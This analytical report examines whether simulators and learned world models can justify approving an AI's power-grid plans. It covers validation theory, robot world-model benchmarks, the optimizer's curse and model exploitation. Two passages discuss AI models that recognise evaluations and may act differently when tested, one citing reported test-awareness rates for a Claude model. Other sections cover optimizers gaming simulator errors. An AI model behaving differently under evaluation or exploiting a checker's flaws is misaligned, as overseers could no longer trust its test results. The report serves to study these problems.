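Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and people expect 2 percent inflation. In years when inflation unexpectedly reaches 4 percent, output is 1 percent above trend. Once people expect 4 percent, the difference in brackets is zero and the gain disappears. An economist looking only at the earlier years might wrongly conclude that permanent 4 percent inflation would keep output 1 percent above trend.

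Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts. He attributed this partly to forecasters adjusting their equations for recent errors, which let them track a changing relationship between variables for a few months without knowing why it was changing. The models' short-term accuracy was therefore no evidence that they could compare policies.

Suppose the AI's plan for the frost week includes a permanent tariff that doubles the price of electricity between five and eight every evening. The simulator's estimate of how households respond comes from twelve evenings on which the utility announced a doubled price a few hours ahead. On those evenings, demand fell by 600 MW, then recovered slowly after eight as people switched things back on by hand. A permanent tariff makes a timer worth buying. If 500,000 households set a 3 kW heater or car charger to start at eight, 1,500 MW of demand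 arrives almost at once. A schedule with 1,000 MW in reserve for that hour would pass in the simulator even though it couldn't cover that jump in demand.

Lucas's remedy was to model how people make decisions, and to compare announced rules that people understand. Their responses are then easier to predict, so policy makers who want to forecast the responses of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". The operator could publish the tariff in advance and use evidence from regions that already have a permanent one.

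Lucas concludes that any change in policy will systematically change the structure of econometric models. This seems too strong for a power grid, since households never learn which of two gas plants holds the reserve. Lucas also doesn't say how large the change would be, and Keynesian economists questioned whether shifts of this kind explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. For a simulated check, I would take his argument as a reason to list everyone who can see the plan and gain by responding to it, including the owners of power plants.

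### AI agents that recognise a simulation

An AI agent can respond to the check itself. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this without acting on it, but cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts. It also criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how those choices changed.

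If the grid operator is approving a fixed list of instructions, the simulator only has to predict how the grid will respond, because the same instructions will be used in the control room. If the AI will run the grid hour by hour, the operator is approving a policy, and the simulator also has to predict what the AI will do. The AI might behave differently if it can tell that it is in a simulation. For example, it might notice that the sensor readings are unusually clean and hold more reserve than it would in real operation. Making the simulation more realistic removes some of these clues, but the operator can't be sure of having found them all. Approving a fixed schedule with a short list of permitted departures avoids much of this difficulty.

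### Can anyone establish that the model is right?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that no model of a natural system can be verified, meaning shown to be true. They were writing about models that governments used for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. They accept that mathematics can be verified, because it is a closed system whose symbols mean only what they are defined to mean. A model of groundwater, or of a power grid in winter, is open because it depends on incomplete measurements and on assumptions that may not hold next time.

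Agreement with data doesn't show that a model contains everything it needs, because different models can produce the same output. Suppose the grid lost 6,000 MW of gas-fired capacity last winter. One model attributes all of it to frozen equipment. Another attributes 4,000 MW to frozen equipment and 2,000 MW to gas wells that lost electricity. Both match the recorded loss, but they give different predictions for a schedule that relies on rotating power cuts, because only the second includes the effect of lost electricity on the gas supply.

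Two errors can also cancel out. A simulator that puts both demand and wind power 500 MW too low will predict the reserve correctly until the wind stops, when the true reserve will be 500 MW smaller than predicted. Oreskes and colleagues add that an error too small to notice over the period the records cover can become large over a longer one. They conclude that more observations, and more varied ones, make it more probable that a model is sound but cannot show that it is true.

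Parker shares their worry about overconfidence but thinks the aim should be to test whether a model is adequate for a purpose, rather than to confirm the model. Modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false, as grid engineers do when they use the "DC" approximation. In one of Parker's definitions, a model is adequate for a purpose in a certain type of use if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances.

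Parker's example is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. The claim to test might be that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual method in a climate like today's, will use the model to predict correctly whether the surge passes a dangerous level within 48 hours. Testing this claim doesn't require showing that the model is true, and the claim doesn't apply to other uses. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes climate scientists who gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

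I think Parker's reply succeeds against the conclusion that nobody could ever justify relying on a model, but it leaves the operator with much of the original difficulty. The operator could test adequacy directly by trying the model in a sample of the uses in question, but severe frosts are rare. Milder weeks provide only indirect evidence, and its strength depends on how much a severe frost differs from them. Parker also observes that assessors often don't explain how they combined their findings into a verdict. Judging schedules that engineers write is also a different purpose from judging schedules that an optimizer picked from ten thousand, so evidence that the model is adequate for the first may not show that it is adequate for the second.

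In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to raise a further problem, that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when the people who produce them are not the people who use them. Wallis is discussing models of data, but a grid operator who buys a simulator is in a similar position. The vendor may know what the simulator leaves out but not that someone will use it to approve an AI's tariff.

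### Writing down the limits

A simulator will usually return a number for any plan that it can read, including one far outside its intended use. The operator can prevent this by writing the limits as conditions that a program checks before the simulator runs. For the frost week they might look like this:

| Subject | Limit | A plan that the program refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | −18 to 5 °C; below −10 °C only with some wind, because the records contain no colder still nights | A schedule for a still night at −14 °C |
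| Actions | At most one restart per plant per day | One that restarts the old plant twice on Tuesday |
| People | Price changes on at most twelve evenings a winter | A permanent evening tariff |
| Inputs held fixed | Gas supply, provided that no power cut reaches a gas site | Rotating cuts on lines whose customers nobody has checked |
| Period | 168 hours, with the reservoir at least 40 percent full at the end | One that drains the reservoir by Sunday |
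| Use | Version 4 of the simulator; schedules written by engineers | A schedule from an AI that trained in the simulator |

The weather limit covers the combination of temperature and wind as well as the range of each. Cold nights and still nights may each be common in the records while cold, still nights are missing, and separate limits on temperature and wind would allow such a night. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar discipline for research on world models. They list what a study should declare, including the model version, the horizon and the test conditions, and they mark a safety claim as incomplete if a required item is missing.

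A refusal means that the simulator cannot assess the plan. Giving the plan a poor score instead would treat missing knowledge as a penalty, which a large enough saving elsewhere could offset. After a refusal, the operator can extend the model, ask for a different schedule or send the plan to engineers who will judge it by other means.

The program also has to check during each rollout that the plan stays within what the model covers, because a plan can start there and leave later. Suppose 40 of 1,000 simulated weeks reach a state that the model doesn't cover, and none of the other 960 ends in a power cut. Dropping the 40 would leave no power cuts in the results, but counting them as unknown means that up to 4 percent of the weeks might contain one, which is far too many to show that the plan meets a limit of 0.5 percent.

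Zou stresses that someone must keep checking the assumptions once a system is in use. If Wednesday's forecast changes to a still night at −14 °C, the approval given on Sunday no longer covers the rest of the week.

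## Testing the model against the real world

The model may give a wrong verdict even on a schedule that stays within all of these limits. The direct way to find out is to run the same policies in the model and in reality, and compare how often each policy fails in the two. Much of the recent evidence comes from robotics, because a robot can attempt the same task hundreds of times, while a grid operator has few chances to run such a test in a hard frost. Real robot trials are still slow, so researchers want a learned world model that can replace some of them. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work.

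### How the comparison works

Suppose the task is to stack two cups. Researchers choose several policies of different skill and a set of starting positions. They run every policy from every start on a real robot and record which attempts succeed. Then they run the same policies from the same starts in the world model, which in most of these studies generates video. The model takes the first camera image and the policy's first actions and generates the next images. The policy uses those images to choose its next actions, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. A person or a program judges from the video whether the robot stacked the cups. The researchers then have a real success rate and a predicted one for each policy.

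Simulating a policy's complete run is harder than predicting the next image of a recording, because an early error changes what the policy sees and therefore what it does. Ma and colleagues had three people score complete runs from several video models against the real outcomes. On their scale, a distorted video with the right outcome scores higher than a clean one with the wrong outcome. They found that a model's usefulness for evaluating policies depended mainly on whether its video kept following the robot's actions over long runs, and much less on how realistic individual images looked.

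### A perfect ranking with every failure rate wrong

Let $p_i$ be the real failure rate of policy $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the rate that the model predicts. The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap between them over $n$ policies:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat p_i - p_i|.$$

The *linear correlation*, or Pearson's $r$, measures how close the pairs of rates lie to a straight line:

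$$r = \frac{\sum (\hat p_i - \bar{\hat p})(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum (\hat p_i - \bar{\hat p})^2 \, \sum (p_i - \bar p)^2}},$$

where a bar marks an average. It is 1 if they all lie on one rising line, and about 0 if there is no linear trend. The *rank correlation*, or Spearman's $\rho$, is the same calculation with each rate replaced by its place in the order. It is 1 if the model puts the policies in the right order.

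Here are five invented policies and two invented models:

| Policy | Real failure rate | Model X predicts | Model Y predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 16% |
| B | 20% | 4% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 6% | 36% |
| D | 40% | 8% | 35% |
| E | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Linear correlation | | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Mean absolute error | | 24 points | 4.4 points |

Model X scores a perfect 1 on both correlations, but every failure rate it predicts is a fifth of the real rate. Both correlations equal 1 whenever the predicted and real rates fall on a rising straight line, even if every prediction is far too low. If the rule is to approve policies that fail at most 20 percent of the time, model X approves all five, including one that fails half the time. Model Y scores lower on both correlations but correctly approves only A and B.

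Model X is better for choosing the best policy. It ranks A first, while model Y ranks B first, and B's real failure rate is twice A's. Someone could also correct model X's predictions by multiplying them by five, but they could only learn that factor from real trials, and it might not hold for a sixth policy.

### What the robot studies found

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that results from their video model agree very closely with those from real robots. They tested eight policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. The model generated 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each, starting from the first images of those trials. Across the eight policies, the simulated results had a linear correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard.

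These figures are based on scores from 0 to 5 that a vision-language model, which can interpret images, gives each run. It gives partial credit for progress, even in some runs where the world model breaks down and an object vanishes. This is sensible for comparing policies, since it avoids penalizing policies for the world model's faults, but such a score can't be checked against a limit on failures. When Jeon and colleagues counted successes instead, the linear correlation fell to 0.901. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight policies. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.54 to 0.98.

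They also edited the starting images to show places where large numbers of real trials would be infeasible, such as a spacecraft, a nuclear facility and a mine tunnel. Scores in these scenes still had a 0.970 correlation with the leaderboard, which they take as a sign that the model could evaluate policies safely before deployment. But the leaderboard is based on tests in ordinary rooms, and no robot was tested in the spacecraft. The correlation shows that the policies kept roughly the same order inside the model when the background changed, which would also happen if the model didn't account for anything that makes a spacecraft different. Similarly, a grid operator who tests a simulator only on mild weeks doesn't know whether its results hold at −14 °C.

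In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) used a video model from Google for the same purpose. Such work would be hard for outsiders to repeat because evaluation systems of this kind are often closed, as Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) note in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. Their openly available simulator also ranked policies much as tests on real robots did.

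In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the absolute accuracy of their video model by running eight policies from the same 300 starting states, once in the model and once in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. The policies succeeded between 29.3 and 85.0 percent of the time in LIBERO. The video model ranked all eight correctly, and its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 points on average and never by more than 7.0. Chance alone can shift a success rate by two or three points in 300 trials, so the test could hardly have shown a much smaller average error.

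They also tested a publicly released video model that had further training on LIBERO. Its linear correlation was 0.91, which sounds good, but its mean error was 8.3 points, and it was worst on the best policies:

| Success in LIBERO | Success in the comparison model |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The best policy was ranked last of the three. The correlation stays high because the weaker policies are so much worse that most of the ordering is easy to get right. It mostly reflects the difference between good and bad policies, so it is little help in choosing between two good ones.

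LIBERO is a simulator too, so these results show that one model can reproduce another. This is a useful test because a conventional simulator records exactly what happened and can run nearly unlimited trials, and a video model that can't match it would probably not match a real robot either. But if LIBERO gets friction wrong, a video model trained on LIBERO can learn the same wrong friction and score better because of it. The errors can also add up, so if PrimeSim is 3 points from LIBERO and LIBERO is 10 points from reality, PrimeSim could be 13 points from reality.

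### Failed grasps that look like successes

Recordings of robots mostly show tasks going well, because people collect them to teach robots what to do. A model trained on them gets many examples of objects rising after a gripper closes and few of objects staying on the table. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting error, in which the gripper misses the object but the generated video shows it rising anyway.

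One test measured how often video models show a failed attempt as a success. Four policies made 240 attempts at two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, and 144 failed. Two video models then generated videos from the starting images and recorded actions, and people who didn't know which model had made each video judged whether it showed a success. Ctrl-World, an existing model, showed 26 of the 144 failures as successes, while DreamTrue showed 12. Over 24 combinations of task, policy and setting, the mean absolute error was 12.92 points for Ctrl-World and 7.08 for DreamTrue.

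DreamTrue's average bias was only 0.42 points, because it also showed 11 real successes as failures and the two kinds of error almost cancelled:

$$\frac{12 - 11}{240} = 0.42\%.$$

In a safety check, the two kinds of error don't cancel out. A good plan that fails the check costs money, while a bad plan that passes may cause the harm the check was meant to prevent. A checker therefore needs to know the share of real failures that the model passed, which here was 12 of 144, or 8.3 percent. This test was also easier than a closed-loop test, because the policies' actions came from the RoboTwin runs. It resembles checking a fixed schedule rather than a policy that reacts hour by hour.

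To reduce these errors, Li and colleagues altered the recorded actions so that some would miss, had the model generate videos of the results, and trained it to avoid visible faults such as objects floating in mid-air. On 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48 percent to 6 percent. On unaltered recordings, the overall video quality score barely changed, from 72.84 before this training to 72.51 after. Testing only on unaltered recordings would therefore have hidden the improvement, or even ranked the worse model slightly higher.

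### One model, three different correlations

*BWM* (BWM Team, 2026) reports results for six world models on a shared benchmark, WorldArena. The test uses five versions of one policy, trained on 10 to 100 percent of the available data, and compares their results in each world model with those in RoboTwin. The linear correlations range from 0.483 to 0.986, so how much a test in a world model can be trusted depends heavily on which model is used.

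Ctrl-World had the highest figure, 0.986. The team then retrained it on scenes from their own laboratory and compared its predictions with a real robot's results, using a single policy on six tasks with 25 attempts each. Ctrl-World overstated the success rate on all six tasks. For example, it predicted that the robot would push a ball into a box in 80 percent of attempts, but the robot did so in 32 percent. The team was testing a competitor to its own model. With only 25 attempts per task, each rate has a margin of error of almost 20 points, but errors in the same direction on all six tasks are unlikely to be chance.

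| World model | Tested by | What was compared | Reference | Linear correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | *BWM* | 5 versions of a policy | RoboTwin simulator | 0.986 | not given |
| Ctrl-World | Li and colleagues | 24 task, policy and setting combinations | RoboTwin simulator | 0.860 | 12.9 points |
| Ctrl-World | *BWM* | 6 tasks, one policy | Real robot | 0.188 | 28.0 points |
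| BWM, trained on successes only | *BWM* | 6 tasks, one policy | Real robot | 0.159 | 36.7 points |
| BWM, trained on failures too | *BWM* | 6 tasks, one policy | Real robot | 0.908 | 14.7 points |

The three Ctrl-World figures measure different things. Telling a well-trained policy from a poorly trained one is easier than telling which of six tasks will be hard for a given policy. An operator checking schedules for different kinds of weather has to make a comparison closer to the harder one. The last two rows support the diagnosis in *DreamTrue*, because adding failed runs to the training data removed more than half of the error.

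Even a thorough comparison may not carry over to another site. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated copy of a workspace from a short video and checks it by running policies both in the copy and on the real robot. The simulator calculates physics only for the robot, the movable objects and a ground plane, and everything else is just a picture. A simulated arm could so pass through a shelf, and the comparison would reveal this only if the real arm happened to hit one.

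### Errors of the judge

Some of the error comes from judging whether a run succeeded. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which the best of thirteen automatic judges based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge recognises.

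Suppose such a judge is right 77 percent of the time on both, whatever the policy. If a policy really fails with probability $p$, the judge reports a failure rate of

$$0.77\,p + 0.23\,(1-p) = 0.23 + 0.54\,p.$$

A policy that fails 10 percent of the time appears to fail 28 percent of the time, while one that fails 50 percent of the time appears to fail 50 percent. The apparent failure rate rises in a straight line with the true rate, so with enough runs both correlations would be perfect. An automatic judge can therefore be good enough to rank policies on a leaderboard but useless for checking whether a policy stays under a 5 percent failure limit, even if the world model makes no mistakes.

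An exact rule doesn't always solve the problem. The survey describes an analysis of failed runs, about a quarter of which had a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Simulated runs are cheap but biased, and real ones are expensive but correct. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them in a method called SureSim. The researcher draws starting conditions at random, simulates all of them, and also runs a small random selection on the real robot. Each real trial then has a simulated twin, and the average difference between twins estimates the simulator's bias. In the simpler of their two versions, the estimate of the real success rate is

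$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i),$$

where $f$ is a simulated outcome, $Y$ a real one (1 for success, 0 for failure), $N$ the number of extra simulations and $n$ the number of pairs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 of 100 real trials and in 80 of their simulated twins, and the twins disagree in 16 cases. Another 2,000 simulations succeed 78 percent of the time. The simulator is 10 points too optimistic on the pairs, so the estimate is 78 − 10 = 68 percent. With the usual normal approximation, the 95 percent intervals are:

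| Data used | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 simulations alone | 78% | ±1.8 points |
| The 100 real trials alone | 70% | ±9.0 points |
| Both, with the correction | 68% | ±7.8 points |

The first interval is by far the narrowest and probably excludes the true value, because extra simulations reduce the noise but not the bias. The third is valid and somewhat narrower than the second. Getting the same margin without the simulator would take about 132 real trials, so the simulator saves roughly a quarter of them. Badithela and colleagues report savings of 20 to 25 percent or more with two robot policies. They use a stricter method than the normal approximation, so their intervals are valid for any number of trials.

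When real and simulated outcomes correlate weakly, the saving disappears. With many simulations, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between twins, whose variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y - f) = \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\,c\,\sigma_Y \sigma_f,$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of real and simulated outcomes and $c$ is the correlation between twins. If the two standard deviations are equal, this becomes $2\sigma^2(1-c)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for real trials alone. The correction helps only if $c$ is above one half. At 0.6 it saves 20 percent of the real trials, and at 0.9 it saves 80 percent. At 0.3 the combined interval is wider than the one from real trials alone, because subtracting a nearly unrelated number only adds noise.

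Badithela and colleagues describe a case where the simulator differed too much from reality to help. They also offer a hedged version of SureSim, which combines its interval with one from the real trials alone so that a poor simulator affects the result less.

The correlation $c$ concerns whether the simulated robot drops the cup in the same attempts as the real one. The impressive figures above mostly compare averages over many attempts, and averaging hides disagreement about individual attempts. Two models can both show a policy failing 30 percent of the time without any of the failures occurring in the same attempts. The *DreamTrue* counts give a correlation with RoboTwin of about 0.80 over the 240 single attempts, compared with 0.964 over the 24 combinations.

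A SureSim interval applies to the average over the conditions the real trials were drawn from. For example, if an operator pairs simulated and real days in a mild December, the interval is valid for mild December days.

### What these tests leave untested

Each correlation above rests on one to eight policies, and the tasks are short. RoboWorld's runs last 30 seconds. PrimeSim can generate up to 105 seconds, but its images were noticeably further from the reference at the end of such runs than at the start. Stacking cups involves nothing comparable to a reservoir emptying or a repair crew running out of spare parts, both of which can happen over a frost week.

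The failures were also ordinary, such as a missed grasp or a dropped block. These happen in a large share of attempts, so a few hundred trials contain plenty of them, but that is far too few trials to learn much about an event that happens once in ten thousand.

Researchers also trained these policies on demonstrations, outside the world model, so the good results apply only to plans that were not selected for scoring well in it. An operator with an AI planner may have no such plans.

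Li, Luo and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in a simulator carries over to the physical world. The studies here did measure this, though several used a second simulator in place of the physical world.

### When a ranking is enough and when it isn't

An operator who has to run one of two schedules only needs to know which is safer. A high rank correlation is useful evidence that the model can identify the safer one if the tested policies were about as close in quality as the two schedules. A correlation over policies that succeed between 29 and 85 percent of the time doesn't show that the model can correctly rank two policies that succeed 82 and 85 percent of the time.

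Approving a schedule because its predicted failure rate is below a limit requires more evidence. The checker should ask for the signed error on each policy, especially those near the limit, because an average can hide that the model is accurate on poor policies but wrong on good ones. The checker should also ask what share of real failures the model passed, how often the judge was wrong, and whether the reference was reality or another simulator. The test policies should come from the same source as the plans awaiting approval and run for as long as those plans would, in similar conditions. If there are enough real trials for a SureSim interval, its worse end should be within the limit.

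Real grid blackouts are too rare to provide such figures. But the operator can compare the model's predictions with measurements of factors that can lead to a blackout, such as the hourly reserve, the number of plants that fail on a cold night, and how long the old plant takes to restart. If they disagree, the operator has good reason to distrust the predicted blackout risk, though close agreement doesn't prove that the predicted risk is right.

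A safety margin can cover some of the model's error. If the largest error on comparable policies was 7 points, as for PrimeSim, and the limit is a 20 percent failure rate, the checker might approve only predictions of 13 percent or less. Testing eight policies can't establish that 7 points is the worst possible error, so the margin should be at least that large. The limit for the frost week is 0.5 percent, so a 7-point margin would rule out every schedule, even one with no predicted failures. The operator could use a model with errors of that size to choose between schedules, but not to show that either meets the limit.

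## How the search for a good plan finds the model's errors

A safety margin protects the operator only if the schedule under review resembles the plans in the test. A schedule from an optimizer usually doesn't, because the optimizer chose it for its high score. A schedule can score high because it is good or because the simulator errs in its favour, and a longer search finds more schedules of both kinds.

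### Picking the highest score

Suppose a simulator estimates how much each schedule would save compared with a typical one. The true savings follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €100,000. The simulator's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true savings. For a schedule picked at random, the simulator is therefore unbiased, and it overstates the savings as often as it understates them.

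An optimizer scores 1,000 schedules and submits the best. Each score is the sum of a true value and an error, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages

$$3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6.$$

The true savings and the model's errors vary by the same amount here, so on average half of any predicted saving is real. The winning schedule is predicted to save €460,000 but actually saves about €230,000.

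The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It requires no cunning from the optimizer and no systematic fault in the model. How much of a score is real depends on how widely the true values and the errors spread, with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$:

$$E[\text{true value} \mid \text{score}] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2} \times \text{score}.$$

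Late in a search, the optimizer may be comparing small variations on a schedule that is already good. If the variations' true values have a standard deviation of only 0.2 while the model's errors still have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 variations scores 3.3 above the average but is really only 0.13 better. This assumes the errors are independent. Schedules that differ by ten minutes at one plant probably share most of their error, and shared error doesn't affect which one scores highest.

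The optimizer's curse is mild when the choices are few and differ widely in value. If two schedules are equally good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is too high by 0.56 on average. This excess falls to 0.21 if the schedules' true values differ by 2, and to 0.01 if they differ by 4. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original paper's figures, which came from a faulty simulation, but the pattern remained.

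Someone who ignores the curse can badly misjudge whether a plan meets a limit. Suppose the operator wants to save at least €400,000, which is a score of 4, and the winner of the 1,000 scores 4.6. An engineer who knows only that the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 might give the schedule a 73 percent chance of actually meeting the target. The correct figure is below 1 percent, because the true value of a schedule with that score averages 2.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A limit on predicted risk raises the same problem.

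Searching is still worthwhile in this example, because the winner's true value keeps rising with the number of schedules, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$ for $N$ schedules. The operator should run the search but not trust the winning score as an estimate of that value.

### When the errors have fat tails

Searching may not pay if the errors have a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme errors become rare so slowly that they can dominate the result. Suppose the errors follow the density

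$$f(x) = \frac{2}{\pi (1+x^2)^2},$$

which also has a standard deviation of 1. An error above 5 now occurs about once in 600 schedules, compared with once in 3.5 million for the normal distribution. The table gives the average score and true value of the best-scoring schedule under each kind of error.

| Schedules compared | Normal errors: score | Normal errors: true value | Fat-tailed errors: score | Fat-tailed errors: true value |
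|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 17 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.06 |

With fat-tailed errors, the operator does better with a hundred schedules than with a million. A schedule that scores 81 is most likely an ordinary one with an error of about 81. Errors that large are rare, but a true value of 40, which would need an error of only 41 to reach the same score, practically never occurs. A very high score therefore indicates a large error and gives almost no information about the schedule's true value.

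Simulators can easily have errors like this. Suppose a programmer forgot to stop the reservoir's water level from falling below empty. Most schedules never drain the reservoir, so their scores are correct, but a schedule that keeps drawing water from the empty reservoir gets credit for unlimited electricity.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result about language models trained to score well with a learned reward model. If the reward model's errors have fat tails, a language model can reach a very high reward without becoming more useful. Training can keep making the language model more useful if the tails are light.

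The operator rarely knows which kind of error the simulator has. An ordinary test of 100 schedules would probably show no error above 5 with either kind.

### Situations with little data

So far, this report has treated the model's errors as random across schedules. In practice, a learned model's errors cluster where it has little data, and an optimizer can choose plans that lead there.

Take the old plant again, whose restart the simulator puts at two hours when in deep frost it needs nine. Engineers test the simulator on 1,000 hours from past winters. It is right about 990 of them, and the ten errors all come from restarts in deep frost. Schedule A keeps the plant running all week. Schedule B stops it every night and begins the restart at five for the morning peak at seven, which saves €20,000 of fuel a night. The simulator prefers B by

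$$7 \times €20{,}000 = €140{,}000.$$

In reality, the plant comes back at two in the afternoon. If its output is 300 MW, the operator has to replace 2,100 MWh every day, and at an extra €100 per MWh this costs €210,000. B is therefore the more expensive schedule by

$$7 \times (€210{,}000 - €20{,}000) = €1{,}330{,}000.$$

A simulator that is right 99 percent of the time has picked the worse of two schedules. The 99 percent describes the mix of situations in past winters, and B has a different mix. Leaving aside knock-on effects, the error in a plan's score is

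$$\text{error}(\pi) = \sum_s n_\pi(s)\, e(s),$$

where $n_\pi(s)$ is the number of times plan $\pi$ leads to situation $s$, and $e(s)$ is the model's error there. A test on past records uses the historical values of $n$. An optimizer can change them, and it gets a better score whenever it picks situations where the error is favourable.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) measures such a shift in a battle game with ten heroes, using a policy trained inside a learned world model. The world model was well calibrated on the games in its training data, but on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as actually fell.

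Some learning programs make the problem worse because they assume uncertain options will turn out well, which encourages them to explore. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) found that such a program can keep choosing the least accurate of several learned models. This wastes effort during exploration, and in a safety check it would mean trusting whichever model makes the most favorable prediction.

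### From evolved robots to a cheated video game

Researchers have known about model exploitation since at least the 1990s. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) traces the problem back to evolutionary robotics, in which a program develops robot controllers in simulation by keeping the best performers and varying them. Some of these controllers relied on quirks of the simulator and failed on real robots. A 1996 paper on control used the verb "exploit" in this sense, but the phrase "model exploitation" became common only after 2018.

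In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber published a well-known demonstration in *World Models*. In the video game they used, the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict the next image in compressed form and whether the player dies. They then trained a player entirely inside this network.

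In early experiments, the player found movements that kept the imagined monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the player could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a player usually reaches situations unlike the training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. The player also received the network's internal state, which made the tricks easier to find. An AI that can read the inner workings of the operator's simulator would have the same advantage.

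Ha and Schmidhuber then trained players in versions of the network with different amounts of randomness:

| Randomness setting | Score in the network | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two players with nearly perfect scores in the network were slightly worse than random. At the top row's setting, the monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, so the player had nothing to exploit or learn and still scored almost perfectly. The top row is often retold as the purest case of cheating, but the vanishing fireballs are the better example of exploitation.

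### False successes in robot training

Many robotics researchers now train policies in learned video models. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, names model exploitation as the failure mode of this approach. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *WoVR* that exploitation starts when a policy trains on videos in which failed grasps look like successes, so the policy is rewarded for failing.

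During their training runs, the policy's success rate in the video model could keep rising while its rate in the test environment lagged behind. The test environment was itself a simulator, LIBERO, so these curves compare one model with another. They also varied the video model's training data. The final success rate on two groups of tasks averaged 75.8 percent without extra recordings, 77.5 percent with 1,000 extra recordings of the original policy, and 82.5 percent with 1,000 of the partly trained policy. This fits the idea that the video model's important errors lie in the situations the policy reaches as it improves.

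Training helped despite the false successes. Over three tasks with a real Franka arm, it raised the average success rate from 51 to 80 percent. Measures to limit exploitation contributed to that result, but an earlier method without them still reached 64.5 percent.

Viewers can't judge whether a generated video is correct by how sharp it looks. In *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 50 short generated videos and found hallucinations in 18. When a hallucinated video was paired at random with a faithful one, an automatic rating of image quality scored the hallucinated one lower only 31 percent of the time. Guessing would pick it 50 percent of the time, although with so few videos the rating's true figure could be close to that.

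They also tested whether false successes harm training by reducing the reward for imagined attempts that looked unreliable. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the final success rate was 77.2 percent with this penalty and 69.2 percent without it. On a second group the rates were 52.2 and 49.6 percent, and on a third the rate was slightly lower with the penalty, at 61.6 percent against 64.0. A stronger penalty brought the third group to 66.2 percent, but choosing a penalty by its result is a small case of the optimizer's curse. The evidence that false successes harm training is therefore good for the first group of tasks and weak for the other two.

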